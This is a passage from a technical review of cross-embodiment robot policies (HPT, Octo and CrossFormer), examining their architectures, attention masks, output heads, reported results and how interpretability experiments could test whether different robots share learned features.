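| HPT-Huge | 80 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |

The measure of HPT's pretraining was the average loss on held-out trajectories, in most cases from the 27 default datasets. More data lowered the loss as long as the model and the amount of training grew too. With HPT-Small and a fixed number of training steps, improvement stopped at around 1,000 trajectories per dataset. Larger trunks also reached lower losses before levelling off, and it made no significant difference whether the extra parameters went into more layers or wider ones. The runs that grew towards a billion parameters also used larger batches and more data, so trunk size alone doesn't explain their lower losses.

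The number of datasets is more relevant to whether robots share features. Wang and colleagues increased it from 10 to 52 while measuring the loss on the same 10 datasets. In their conference slides, they summarise the result as better performance with more diversity. They suspect that training on more embodiments helps the trunk generalise. However, they fixed the number of passes through the data, so adding datasets also gave the trunk more training steps. The trunk may have learned something from the 42 extra datasets that helps on the first 10, but part of the gain could come from the longer training.

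A larger trunk could lower the average loss either by representing shared features more accurately or by having room for more separate features for each robot. Even a clear gain from larger trunks would therefore not show whether robots share features.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower loss on recordings doesn't guarantee that the policy will perform better on a robot, since the recordings don't show how errors compound when the policy is in control.

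### Moving the trunk to a new robot in simulation

To use HPT on a new robot, Wang and colleagues replace the old stems and heads with a randomly initialized stem and head, which they train on demonstrations from that robot. The procedure they define keeps the trunk frozen, but in many of their experiments they fine-tune it too. The two approaches provide different evidence about shared features, because a frozen trunk has to process the new robot's tokens with features it learned from other datasets, whereas fine-tuning can replace those features. Fine-tuning also changes the trunk's weights, so it is no longer the trunk that the other robots use.

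The simulated tests used the benchmarks Meta-World, RoboMimic and Fleet-Tools, with 20 to 100 demonstrations per task. Each result averages five training runs, and each test covers 50 episodes. Wang and colleagues compared these approaches:

- *No Trunk* connects the new stem directly to the new head.
- *From Scratch* includes a trunk, but all its weights start out random.
- *Pretrained Frozen* uses a pretrained trunk and trains only the stem and head.
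- *Pretrained Finetuned* starts from a pretrained trunk and trains the whole network, with either HPT-Base or HPT-XLarge.

Policies with pretrained trunks succeeded more often, and Wang and colleagues report a gain of over 20% on unseen tasks across simulated and real robots. That figure is for fine-tuned policies, so it doesn't measure what a frozen trunk contributes. The difference between frozen and fine-tuned trunks may also partly reflect their size. The trunk is HPT-Small in the general description of the tests, but the fine-tuned policies start from HPT-Base or HPT-XLarge.

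It's also unclear whether the trunk had already trained on the simulated robots. Wang and colleagues state that pretraining for these tests used only real-world embodiments. But according to the results caption, the trunks came from the larger pretraining setting, whose 52 datasets include 741 trajectories from Meta-World and 180 from RoboMimic. If the caption is right, the trunk had already trained on data from two of the benchmarks, so the tests are weaker evidence of transfer to new bodies.

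HPT did about as well as specialised policies on two other simulated tasks. It matched Diffusion Policy at pushing a T-shaped block, with about 78% success. It reached about 60% at passing a cube between ALOHA's two arms, similar to the policy that Zhao and colleagues designed for that robot. Each figure is the best of several checkpoints, each tested in 50 episodes. Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations HPT needed on the ALOHA task. The trunk had been pretrained with a simpler type of head than those used for these tasks, so its features were useful to more than one kind of head.

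The SIMPLER benchmark, which simulates Google's robot, provides less evidence about shared features. Its tasks depend on written instructions and it supplies no proprioception, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned HPT on several dozen trajectories generated by RT-1. This extra training makes the comparison with RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo uneven, because their scores came from an earlier paper.

### Moving the trunk to a new robot in the real world

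Wang and colleagues tested HPT on two real robot setups. One swept up leftovers, poured water and scooped dog food, and the other inserted a switch into a circuit board. They recorded about 100 demonstrations per task. Policies with a pretrained trunk succeeded more often than those with no trunk or a trunk trained from scratch.

They compared the most methods on the sweeping task, with 15 trials for each:

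| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| From scratch, without proprioception | 26.7% |
| From scratch | 43.3% |
| Voltron (pretrained vision only) | 46.7% |
| R3M (pretrained vision only) | 50.0% |
| VC-1 (pretrained vision only) | 53.3% |
| HPT, with proprioception added only after pretraining | 63.3% |
| HPT-Base | 70.0% |
| HPT-XLarge | 76.7% |

A trial counted as half a success if the robot swept only some of the piles onto the plate. HPT-Base's lead over training from scratch amounts to four successes in 15 trials, which is sizeable, but 15 trials are too few to measure it precisely. Its lead over HPT without pretrained proprioception is only one success.

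Pretraining on robot readings from many datasets is the main new feature of HPT's inputs, but these two HPT versions differed only slightly on this task, so most of the benefit remained without it. The pretraining losses are better evidence for including the readings, because HPT predicted the recorded actions less accurately when Wang and colleagues removed either the readings or the images.

They label the HPT policies in this comparison "finetuned", which in the simulated tests meant training the whole network. But in their appendix, they give the size of the trainable part as "no more than 3Mb". If this means 3 million parameters, the trainable part can't include even HPT-Base's trunk, which has 12.6 million, so the trunk may have been frozen. The results on the sweeping task would then be better evidence that a new robot can use existing features.

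However, both setups in these tests used the same arm, a Franka Panda. They counted as different embodiments because their cameras and commands differed. One took relative hand movements as commands and the other took absolute poses. The Franka is one of the most common arms in Open X-Embodiment, so the trunk had probably trained on data from other Frankas. The tests therefore show transfer to new cameras, commands and tasks more clearly than transfer to a new arm.

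### Whether the trunk is "embodiment agnostic"

Wang and colleagues describe the trunk as learning a "task and embodiment agnostic shared representation". On their project page, they also describe HPT as aligning different embodiments to a shared latent space, meaning that their tokens all lie in one vector space. If "agnostic" only means that the same trunk weights process every robot's tokens, the description is correct by design. The claim that the activations represent a situation the same way for every robot would be much stronger.

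No term in the training loss compares two robots or rewards similar tokens for similar situations, such as two grippers that are both 5 cm from a cup.

A stem can also easily mark its tokens as coming from a particular dataset. The released code, as listed in *HPT*, gives the stem's last layer a bias, a constant vector that it adds to every token. Suppose ALOHA's stem adds a large value along a direction that all the other stems leave at zero. A trunk unit with a large negative weight on that direction would then switch off for ALOHA, and a unit with a positive weight could be active only for ALOHA. The trunk could thus process ALOHA's tokens differently throughout, even though all robots share its weights. Training would favour such a marker whenever it made the predicted actions more accurate.

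The appendix contains almost no evidence about what happens inside the trunk. Wang and colleagues report one initial look at the attention maps, which showed "dense attention weight" on the proprioception and vision tokens. The default setup has no other tokens, so this reveals little. They did not probe the trunk for the robot's identity or compare its activations between robots.

The best evidence for shared features would therefore be a policy that succeeds with a new stem and head on a frozen trunk. Gradients flow back through the frozen trunk to the new stem, so the stem learns to produce tokens that the trunk already processes usefully. If this policy clearly outperforms one without a trunk, the trunk is likely contributing something it learned from other datasets. But this doesn't show which features the new robot uses, or whether the earlier robots share them with each other.

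In the earlier example of a trunk of width 512, robot A uses one half of the numbers and robot B uses the other. The stem of a new robot, C, could learn to write only into A's half. C might then perform well with the frozen trunk and would share features with A, but A and B would still share none. We would also learn nothing about C from a fault found in B's half. A new Franka could succeed similarly by producing tokens like those from an older Franka dataset.

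Alternatively, the trunk may mostly pass information through. Transformers have skip connections, which carry each token forward and add each layer's output to it. A lot of the input can therefore survive even when the layers have random weights, and a trained stem and head could use it. The *No Trunk* and *From Scratch* policies don't rule this out, because the first has no trunk and the second trains its trunk. A frozen trunk with random weights would be a better control, but Wang and colleagues' baselines don't include one.

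Another control would be a trunk pretrained on a single dataset. If a new arm did equally well with that trunk and with one pretrained on 27 datasets, its success would not depend on features learned from many bodies. If the trunk with 27 datasets did much better, and both had trained equally long on the same number of trajectories, the variety of the data would be the likely reason. Researchers would still need to compare the activations to separate the effect of varied bodies from that of varied rooms, objects and tasks.

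## Readout tokens: how Octo takes actions out of a shared transformer

HPT averages the trunk's output tokens and passes the average to a head. Octo (Ghosh et al., 2024) instead adds a learned readout token to the sequence. The token gathers information from the instruction and camera images as it passes through the trunk, and the head turns its final activation into actions. Information never flows from the readout token to the other tokens, which makes some interventions on Octo easy to interpret and others pointless.

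Octo is open source and comes in two sizes, Octo-Small with 27 million parameters and Octo-Base with 93 million. Both have 12 layers and were trained on about 800,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Octo-Small represents each token with 384 numbers, and Octo-Base uses 768.

### From instructions and images to tokens

A frozen language model, T5-base, converts the instruction into 16 tokens. A few convolutional layers process each camera image, and Octo splits the result into patches that cover 16 × 16 pixels each. The main camera's image gives 256 tokens, and the smaller wrist camera image gives 64. Octo adds one readout token per time step. It receives images from the current and previous time steps, so a full sequence with an instruction has 16 + 2 × (256 + 64 + 1) = 658 tokens.

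Octo has one input module for each kind of input, whereas HPT has one for each robot or dataset. Octo also compresses images far less, dividing them into small patches. With larger patches of 32 × 32 pixels, it was worse at grasping and other precise tasks. The small patches could also help interpretability researchers, because each token starts out representing a known part of the image. Researchers could replace only the tokens that cover the robot's arm, for example, although later layers mix information between patches.

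Octo can also take a goal image, a picture of the finished task, instead of an instruction. During training, the goal image was a random later frame from the same recording. Ghosh and colleagues randomly removed either the instruction or the goal image so the policy would learn to work with either one alone. On the WidowX arm, the success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with instructions, probably because the images contain more information about how to do the task.

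The Octo paper describes goal images as task tokens, separate from the camera tokens. But in emb-ai's *Octo-PyTorch*, a reimplementation of the released code, each camera's tokenizer takes both the current image and the goal image, and there is no separate group of goal tokens. If the original code works the same way, the camera tokens contain information about the goal from the first layer. Copying them from one goal-directed run into another would then change the task as well as the scene.

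### Which tokens can read which

A mask sets some of the attention weights to zero, so that a token cannot read certain others. Octo applies its mask to whole blocks of tokens:

| Reading token | Task | Cameras, step 1 | Readout, step 1 | Cameras, step 2 | Readout, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | ? | ? | no | ? | no |
| Cameras, step 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Readout, step 1 | yes | yes | ? | no | ? |
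| Cameras, step 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Readout, step 2 | yes | yes | ? | yes | ? |

The question marks are cells that the paper's description doesn't specify. The argument below depends only on the two readout columns being "no" for every task and camera token.

Let Sₗ be the activations of all task and camera tokens after layer *l*, and Rₗ those of the readout tokens. One layer then calculates

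Sₗ₊₁ = f(Sₗ)

Rₗ₊₁ = g(Sₗ, Rₗ)

R doesn't appear in the first equation because the mask gives the readout tokens zero weight. S₀ depends only on the instruction and the images, so S₁ through S₁₂ do too. For a given input and given trunk weights, the task and camera activations are therefore the same whichever head is attached, and changing a readout token can't affect them within that pass.

This independence has two limits. The first equation holds for fixed weights, but during training the error at the head flows back through the readout token and changes the trunk's weights, so the head influences which features the trunk learns. The equations also cover only one pass. If an edit at the readout token moves the arm differently, the next camera image will change, and so will the camera activations.

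The original release of Octo may not follow the table exactly, because version 1.5 fixed an off-by-one error in the attention mask, according to its model card (rail-berkeley, *octo-base-1.5*). A researcher can test this by adding a large vector to the readout token and checking that the camera tokens do not change at all. Both runs must use the same implementation, because theguy21 found rounding differences of up to about 0.01 on identical inputs after converting the model to PyTorch (*octo-base-1.5 (PyTorch)*).

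Version 1.5 also repeats the instruction's tokens at every time step, so anyone swapping the instruction by patching has to replace every copy. Otherwise, the policy will receive both the old and the new instruction.

### What patching can reveal

The equations fix the outcome of some experiments in advance:

| Intervention | Certain in advance | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a different head | Task and camera activations stay the same | Whether the head can use them |
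| Edit the readout token before the last layer | Task and camera activations stay the same | How the action changes |
| Edit camera tokens after layer 12 | The action stays the same | None |
| Copy the whole readout token after layer 12 from another run | The head receives the other run's input | None |
| Edit camera tokens after an earlier layer | Nothing | Whether and how the action changes |

The readout token's last update, R₁₂ = g(S₁₁, R₁₁), uses the camera activations from layer 11, so editing the camera tokens after layer 12 has no effect on the action. A probe might still find a cup's position in the camera tokens after layer 12, but the policy cannot use it there.

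Copying the whole readout token from one run into another after the last layer always appears to succeed, because the head receives nothing else from the trunk. If a researcher copies the token from a run in which a WidowX reaches for a carrot into one in which a UR5, another single arm, reaches for a cloth, the head produces the WidowX's commands. This would happen even if the two arms shared no features.

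Copying only the part of the readout activation that lies along one feature's direction would be more informative. If the feature stands for "close the gripper" on the WidowX and the copy also makes the UR5 close its gripper, that is evidence that both arms use the feature. Copying the token after a middle layer could also show the layer by which the movement is determined. The remaining layers still read the UR5's images, so the action depends on how much information the token already held and how much of it those layers overwrite.

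The mask is most helpful for tracing information from the images to the action. For example, a researcher could block the readout token at layer 8 from attending to the patches that show the carrot. The camera activations would not change, so any change in the action must come from what the readout token would have taken from those patches at that layer. In a transformer where the camera tokens can attend to the output tokens, the same block could also change the camera activations in later layers, making the two effects harder to tell apart.

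Comparing camera activations under different heads doesn't test whether robots share features. If someone attached a single-arm head and then an ALOHA head to the same frozen trunk and used the same images, the activations would be identical because of the attention mask, whether or not the trunk represents the two robots in the same way.

### The diffusion head

Octo's head produces a chunk of four actions with seven numbers each, or 28 numbers in total. It starts with 28 random numbers and removes the noise in 20 steps. If xₙ is the chunk with *n* steps left and e is the readout token's final activation, each step computes

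xₙ₋₁ = α(xₙ − γ ε(xₙ, e, n) + z)

Here ε is a small three-layer network that estimates the noise, z is a little fresh random noise, and α and γ are constants set by a fixed schedule. Ghosh and colleagues added noise to recorded action chunks and trained the network to recover the originals.

An error message that emb-ai reproduces shows that the first layer of Octo-Small's noise network has 444 inputs. The chunk accounts for 28, the readout activation for 384, and the other 32 presumably encode the step number. The head's only information about the scene, the task and the robot comes from the 384 numbers in the readout activation.

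Diffusion helps when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose half the demonstrators go around an obstacle on the left, with a command of −0.5, and half on the right, with +0.5. A head trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, 0, and drive the arm into the obstacle. A diffusion head can output either −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of head on Octo-Small, with 40 trials each on a WidowX:

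| Head | Success |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | 83% |
| Squared error | 35% |
| 256 bins per number, as in RT-1-X | 18% |

With the squared-error head, the robot moved very slowly and sometimes failed to rotate its gripper. With the bins, it moved more decisively but often missed the object. The bins may therefore explain part of the gap between RT-1-X and Octo in the earlier comparisons.

Because of the random numbers, the same readout activation can produce a movement to the left in one run and to the right in the next, so comparing one run with an edit to one run without it proves little. Researchers can use the same noise in both runs or compare many samples. Even with the same noise, a small edit could switch the head from one route to the other, so a large change in movement doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is important.

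The trunk runs once per action chunk, and all 20 denoising steps take place in the head. Each camera image therefore produces a single set of trunk activations to study, and these activations do not depend on the noise.

### Identifying the arm from the input

Octo was pretrained only on data from single arms controlled by relative hand commands. All of these arms use the same head and readout token, so the output structure doesn't indicate which arm the policy is controlling. In CrossFormer, by contrast, the position of a readout token indicates the type of action.

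The pretrained Octo doesn't receive joint angles either. Ghosh and colleagues tried adding proprioception, but the resulting policies seemed generally worse. They suspect causal confusion. A robot's state correlates strongly with its next action, so the policy may learn to predict the action from the state and ignore what it should react to. Without proprioception, Octo has to infer which arm it is controlling from the images and the task.

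The scaling of the commands does depend on the robot, but it happens outside the network. In an example by theguy21, the user selects the Bridge dataset's statistics, and the software uses them to convert the head's output into commands for that dataset's WidowX. The same output can therefore move two arms by different distances, as with RT-1-X. Selecting the wrong dataset would make the movements wrong even though every activation was the same.

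This reduces the need for a feature in the trunk that represents the arm. But a feature that identifies the arm or its laboratory would still help if, for example, two datasets use different coordinate frames.

Missing inputs can also reveal which dataset an example came from. Only 27% of the training data includes a wrist camera, and 56% has written instructions. Octo masks out the tokens for missing inputs, so the set of available tokens differs between datasets. If a Franka dataset has wrist images and a WidowX dataset doesn't, a probe could tell the arms apart from that difference alone. Researchers who compare two arms should therefore give Octo the same types of input for both.

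The wording of an instruction can be another clue. For version 1.5, the Octo team added GPT-3.5 rephrasings of the instructions, which may have made the wording less specific to each dataset.

### Tests without further training

Ghosh and colleagues first tested Octo on three arms from its training data. Each arm did two tasks, with 10 trials per task. The tasks were familiar, but object positions, lighting and backgrounds varied. Ghosh and colleagues list the success rates on their project page:

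| Robot | RT-1-X | RT-2-X | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| UR5 | 35% | not tested | 70% |
| Google's robot | 60% | 85% | 80% |

Octo averaged 67% and RT-1-X 38%. Octo also did about as well as the much larger RT-2-X, but the conditions may have differed, because the RT-2-X result on the WidowX came from an earlier paper and RT-2-X's developers ran the tests on Google's robot themselves.

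One set of weights and one head can thus control three different arms, though this alone doesn't show that the arms share features.

A further test with Octo-Small on the WidowX is more informative about transfer. The success rate was 85% on familiar tasks and 80% with new objects, but 40% in new environments and 5% on new skills. The new skills were flipping a cup onto its side, which worked in 1 of 10 trials, and putting a block in a slot, which never worked.

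Ghosh and colleagues describe these as skills that Octo had not seen the WidowX perform. The training mixture included insertion tasks on other robots, such as a pick-up-and-insert dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Octo may not have learned a general feature for insertion from those recordings, it may have learned one but been unable to use it on the WidowX, or the tasks may have required too much precision. Two tasks are not enough to decide between these explanations.

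Larger versions of Octo were more successful on both the WidowX and the UR5, in 10 trials per robot. Octo-Base was also less likely than Octo-Small to close the gripper too early. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign of better visual perception, but they measured only behaviour and didn't examine activations.

### Adding sensors and heads

To fine-tune Octo for a new robot, developers keep the trunk and add modules only where the inputs or outputs change:

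| Change | Weights that start out new | Weights loaded from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor or camera | Its encoder and position embeddings | Trunk and existing encoders |
| Chunks of 8 actions instead of 4 | First and last layers of the noise network | Everything else |
| ALOHA's 14-number commands | Action head | Trunk and existing encoders |

Adding a new head leaves the trunk's task and camera activations unchanged until training starts, but adding a camera can change them immediately, because the existing camera tokens can attend to the new ones. A circuit found with one camera may therefore work differently once there are two, even though the pretrained weights are the same.

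Fine-tuning then updates all the weights, old and new, which worked better than freezing parts of the network. Ghosh and colleagues used around 100 demonstrations and 50,000 training steps per task, which took about five hours on one graphics card.

The Octo paper compared Octo with two baselines. One was a 28-million-parameter policy trained from scratch with a diffusion objective. The other, VC-1, started from an image encoder pretrained on videos and ordinary photographs.

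| Task | New for Octo | From scratch | VC-1 | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy bread in a toaster | Task and setting | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Put a pod in a coffee machine | Task and setting | 45% | 0% | 75% |
| Insert a peg | Force and torque readings | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| Pick up a block | Joint-position commands | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Pick up a Coke can | ViperX arm | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Uncap a pen | Two ViperX arms (ALOHA) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
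| Average | | 20% | 15% | 72% |

The paper's results table lists 20 trials per task, but the appendix lists 10 for the pen task. Octo's lead is so large that the discrepancy hardly matters.

The pen task required the largest change to the output. Ghosh and colleagues trained a new head to predict 64 actions with 14 numbers each, or 896 numbers in all. The robot carried out 12 of these actions before the policy predicted again. Octo succeeded in 80% of trials, although it had previously trained only on single arms.

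It's less clear what made the difference. VC-1 used a squared-error head, and Octo's own success rate on the WidowX had fallen by 48 percentage points when one of these replaced its diffusion head. The policy trained from scratch is a fairer comparison, but it had a different architecture, because Octo's overfitted when trained from scratch on so few demonstrations. The experiments also didn't include a version of Octo pretrained on a single robot and then fine-tuned on these tasks. They show that pretraining on robot data gives a good starting point, but not how much the variety of bodies contributed.

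The ViperX result is the most direct evidence that Octo can transfer to a new arm. The training mixture contained no data from the ViperX but a lot from the WidowX, an arm from the same manufacturer, so Octo may have needed only small adjustments to control the ViperX.

### Whether a circuit survives fine-tuning

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in the pretrained Octo that closes the gripper when it is near an object, and a company fine-tuning Octo for its own arm wants to rely on that finding. During pretraining, the circuit had to work for every robot whose actions depended on it. In fine-tuning, the sum of losses has only the new robot's term, so training does not penalize the trunk for losing features that only the other robots need.

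A feature may also remain useful but change direction. Let v be its direction before fine-tuning and v′ its direction afterwards, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Adding a·v to the activations then increases the feature's strength along v′ by only

a cos θ

If fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction by 60 degrees, steering with the old direction has half the intended effect, and the rest of the added vector lies along directions that may represent something else. At 90 degrees, steering with the old direction doesn't affect the feature at all. A probe fitted before fine-tuning would miss the feature in the same way, although a newly fitted one might find it easily.

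New sensors can replace a circuit altogether. In the peg task, the pretrained trunk might have features that estimate from the images whether the peg has touched the board. The force sensor measures contact directly, so fine-tuning could make the readout token attend to the sensor's tokens instead. The visual features might still respond to contact, but removing them would no longer affect the robot's movement.

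Fine-tuning may also change the weights only slightly, since it starts from a network that already works, and many circuits might survive. Ghosh and colleagues measured only task success, which doesn't show whether they do. A researcher could run the same patching experiment before, during and after fine-tuning, using saved checkpoints, to see when the effect weakens.

If developers froze the trunk, trained only a new readout token and head, and added no sensors, the first equation above would still apply, and every task and camera activation would be the same as before for the same input. The features in those tokens would be unchanged, but the new head might not use them. Ghosh and colleagues found that full fine-tuning works better, which suggests that freezing the trunk would reduce performance somewhat.

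### What later policies kept

CrossFormer keeps Octo's readout tokens but uses several groups of them, one for each type of action. Many VLAs have replaced the readout token with an action expert. In OpenTau, a software library with its own versions of Physical Intelligence's newer policies, the π0.6 action expert has its own weights and can read the vision-language model's activations at every layer. Octo's readout token also reads at every layer, but it uses the trunk's weights and passes a single vector to the head.

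OpenTau's code for π0.7 keeps a modified form of the block-wise mask, in which tokens can attend to their own block and earlier ones. The code places the tokens of the action expert, the part of π0.7 that generates movements, after the others. The vision-language model therefore presumably cannot attend to the expert, just as Octo's camera tokens cannot attend to the readout token. OpenTau also blocks the expert from attending to a second, discrete encoding of the actions.

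If the one-way mask holds, an edit inside the action expert cannot change the vision-language model's activations within the same pass. But researchers no longer have one vector that contains everything the output module receives, so they have to consider many tokens at every layer to trace what the expert uses.

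## Output heads: how CrossFormer drives arms, wheels and legs

CrossFormer (2024) has one trunk and four output heads, and it trains on arms, two-arm robots, wheeled robots and a walking robot from the start. Octo needs fine-tuning to control anything but single arms. Doshi and colleagues trained CrossFormer on 900,000 trajectories in total. These included the single-arm recordings that Octo had used, DROID, 60 hours of driving, 7,000 ALOHA trajectories, 25 minutes of walking by a four-legged Unitree Go1 and 200 trajectories from a Franka arm in their own laboratory.

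### Shared encoders, one trunk and four heads

CrossFormer has four image encoders. One processes the workspace view of arms, one processes the forward view of ground robots, and two process wrist camera views. Only ALOHA and the Go1 supply proprioception. The Go1 supplies 59 readings and no camera images.

The written instruction enters through the image encoders, which use a method called FiLM to scale and shift their internal values according to the instruction. If the policy receives a goal image instead, the encoder processes it together with the current image. Information about the task is therefore spread over the image tokens before they reach the trunk, and there are no separate instruction tokens that a researcher could patch to change the task.

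The trunk has 12 layers and represents each token with 512 numbers. With the encoders and heads, CrossFormer has 130 million parameters. Its heads cover four types of action:

| Head | Numbers per action | Actions per chunk | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm: relative hand movement and gripper | 7 | 4 | 5–15 |
| Navigation: a waypoint relative to the robot | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two arms: joint positions | 14 | 100 | 20 |
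| Quadruped: leg joint positions | 12 | 1 | 20 |

Octo's head turns one readout token into a whole chunk, whereas CrossFormer has a separate readout token for each action in the chunk. Its head only projects that token's final activation r to the right number of dimensions:

a = W r + b

For the single arm, W is a 7 × 512 array. If each head is just this linear map, the four heads together have 35 × 512, or about 18,000, weights, which is about 0.014% of the model's 130 million. In the largest released HPT model, by contrast, nearly half of the parameters are outside the trunk.

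Because the heads are so small, the trunk has to do almost all the computation that converts a situation into commands. If a cup is to the left of the gripper, the trunk's final activation for a single arm has to represent a hand movement to the left. For ALOHA, it has to represent the joint positions that bring the hand there, in a form that a linear map can decode. The last layers must therefore use the same weights to calculate something different for each type of action. Features that both robots share are more likely to lie in earlier layers or in the image tokens.

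The linear head also makes steering at the last layer easy to predict. Adding a vector v to the readout activation changes the action by exactly W v. At most 7 independent directions in the 512-dimensional activation can affect a single arm's command.

During training, CrossFormer minimises the absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions. In the earlier obstacle example, suppose 60% of demonstrators go around on the right (+0.5) and 40% on the left (−0.5). Minimising squared error would give the mean, 0.1, which is close to driving straight into the obstacle, while minimising absolute error gives the median, +0.5. If the demonstrators split evenly, every value from −0.5 to +0.5 has the same average absolute error, so the trained policy could still drive into the obstacle.

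This head uses no random noise, unlike Octo's diffusion head, so any difference between predictions with and without an edit comes from the edit alone.

### The token budget

CrossFormer's context holds 2,135 tokens across five time steps, or 427 per step. In each step, 109 tokens are readouts (4 + 4 + 100 + 1), leaving 318 for observations. ALOHA's 100-token chunk takes up almost a quarter of the sequence.

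Doshi and colleagues don't say how the 318 observation tokens are divided. They could be five 7 × 7 image grids (245 tokens) plus one token for each of the 73 proprioceptive readings (59 from the Go1 and 14 from ALOHA), but other splits are possible.

No robot uses all the available tokens. A WidowX with one workspace camera fills only the tokens for that camera, and its commands come from 4 of the 109 readout tokens. CrossFormer masks the missing observations but keeps their places in the sequence. Packing the tokens more densely would save memory and leave room for more time steps.

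They chose five time steps because navigation needed that much history. The longer context did not make the other robots perform worse.

### How the type of action enters the network

The readout tokens have fixed places in the sequence, which indicate the type of action through position embeddings, learned vectors that mark each place. Doshi and colleagues explain that without fixed places, the model would have to infer the embodiment from the observations alone. This could be difficult because an arm with only a wrist camera and a driving robot can produce similar images. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a model without fixed places may need an extra token at the start of the sequence to identify the embodiment.

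Every sequence contains all four readout groups, whichever robot the policy is controlling. As in Octo, the attention mask prevents observation tokens from attending to readout tokens, so differences that depend on the type of action can arise only in the readout tokens.

A probe can still identify the robot from the set of available inputs, as it can in Octo. Three camera views and 14 joint positions indicate ALOHA, and 59 readings without an image indicate the Go1.

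The mask also seems to stop readout tokens from attending to one another, since Doshi and colleagues state that these tokens attend only to observation tokens. ALOHA's 100 actions would then be unable to influence one another directly. To form one smooth movement, they would all have to be based on the same plan in the observation tokens, and a researcher could look for that plan there.

### Why WidowX and Franka are the natural pair

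The WidowX and the Franka differ in size and joints, but CrossFormer uses the same workspace encoder, four readout tokens and single-arm head for both. Neither arm supplies proprioception, and each had one over-the-shoulder camera in the evaluation. Position embeddings, missing inputs and action chunk length therefore can't explain a difference in activations between these two arms, though they could explain one between a WidowX and ALOHA.

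This makes the pair well suited to testing whether a circuit found on one arm also works on another. A researcher could find the components that close the WidowX's gripper near an object, make the same intervention while the policy controls the Franka, and see whether its gripper responds. The intervention would have to come before the last layer. Because the arms share W, the same edit to the final readout activation would change both commands equally, even if they shared no features.

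The effects of the arm can't be separated from those of its surroundings in the available recordings. Doshi and colleagues used different set-ups for the two arms and gave them different tasks: the WidowX moved a spoon, a mushroom, a cloth and a carrot, while the Franka swept pinecones and flipped a pot. Comparing the arms requires new recordings of both doing the same task in matched scenes.

The two arms also had unequal influence on the trunk. Bridge, the WidowX dataset, makes up 17% of the training mixture, or about 87 examples in each batch of 512. The 200 Franka trajectories from the authors' laboratory make up 8.5%, or about 44 examples. DROID, a far larger Franka dataset, has a listed weight of 0.022%, or about one example in every nine batches. CrossFormer therefore trained on those 200 trajectories repeatedly, and some of what it learned about the Franka may apply only to that laboratory's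 table.

### Results on six robots

Doshi and colleagues compared CrossFormer with two kinds of baseline. One used the same architecture but trained only on the dataset most relevant to the robot, with a smaller network of 5 to 95 million parameters to avoid overfitting. The other was the best earlier method for each robot. The table combines the tasks of each robot:

| Robot | Trials | Single-robot training | Best earlier method | CrossFormer |
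|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 48 | 42% | 33% (Octo) | 40% |
| Franka arm | 39 | 54% | 56% (OpenVLA) | 54% |
| ALOHA | 20 | 50% | 50% (ACT) | 70% |
| LoCoBot, on wheels | 6 | 92% | 48% (ViNT) | 93% |
| Tello quadcopter | 3 | 68% | 68% (ViNT) | 82% |
| Go1 quadruped | 25 minutes | 100% | none | 100% |
| Average | | 67% | 51% | 73% |

ACT is the policy Zhao and colleagues designed for ALOHA, and ViNT is a navigation policy. The LoCoBot and Tello scores are the share of subgoals reached on the route. The Go1 score is its walking reward relative to that of the simulation-trained policy that generated its training data.

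The comparison between 73% and 51% is uneven because only CrossFormer's average includes the Go1, which has no earlier method to compare against. Without the Go1, CrossFormer averages about 68%, single-robot training 61% and the earlier methods 51%. CrossFormer's lead over the earlier methods comes mostly from results on the LoCoBot, which cover six trials.

CrossFormer's lead over single-robot training comes almost entirely from two robots, ALOHA and the Tello. On ALOHA, it succeeded four more times in 20 trials. Each policy flew the Tello only three times. On the WidowX, the Franka, the LoCoBot and the Go1, training on the other robots made practically no difference.

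CrossFormer flew the Tello quadcopter with its navigation head, although its training data contained no quadcopters. The drone kept a constant height, so its inputs and outputs had the same form as a ground robot's. The single-robot baseline, presumably trained on the same ground-robot data, also flew the drone and reached 68% of the subgoals. Most of the ability to control this new body therefore seems to come from driving data alone.

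### What the missing transfer implies

Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not yet show significant positive transfer across embodiments". But they conclude that the architecture can train on data from very different robots without negative transfer, meaning that no robot performs clearly worse because of the other robots' data.

Neither finding shows whether the robots share features. If each arm's own data are enough to learn a good cup detector, a trunk in which the WidowX and the Franka share one detector will score the same as a trunk in which each arm has its own, and both will match single-robot training. Transfer measures whether data from other robots improve behaviour, and a shared feature improves behaviour only if the robot would otherwise have learned a worse one.

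Positive transfer would have been evidence for some kind of sharing, so its absence removes one argument for sharing. The Franka result is the most informative. The Franka had only 200 trajectories in its target dataset, so it had more to gain from other arms' data than the WidowX did, yet CrossFormer and the single-robot policy succeeded the same number of times. The tests were small, however, and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

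CrossFormer can control two robots with little or nothing in common, the Go1 quadruped and the WidowX arm. The Go1 has no camera, its readings come from leg joints, and its head outputs leg positions. The WidowX supplies only images and receives hand movements. A feature that detects cups or tracks the angle of a knee is useful to only one of them. The same weights still drove the Go1 as well as its expert and the WidowX about as well as a policy of its own. This is close to the earlier thought experiment in which two robots use separate halves of one trunk, although nobody has checked whether CrossFormer divides its activations this way.

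Training on less data from one robot would be a stronger test of transfer. For example, one could cut the 200 Franka trajectories to 20, remove the other Franka datasets, and retrain both CrossFormer and the single-robot policy. If CrossFormer then did much better than the single-robot policy, it would have to be using something it learned from other robots. Identifying what it was using would require intervening on the activations.

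### The case for a common action format

CrossFormer's separate heads let each robot keep its usual commands. The alternative is to convert all commands to one format, so that the same number means the same movement on every robot. Yang and colleagues extended this shared format from arms to vehicles. They argued that a hand with a wrist camera and a robot with a forward camera face a similar problem, because both cameras move towards a goal and their images change in much the same way.

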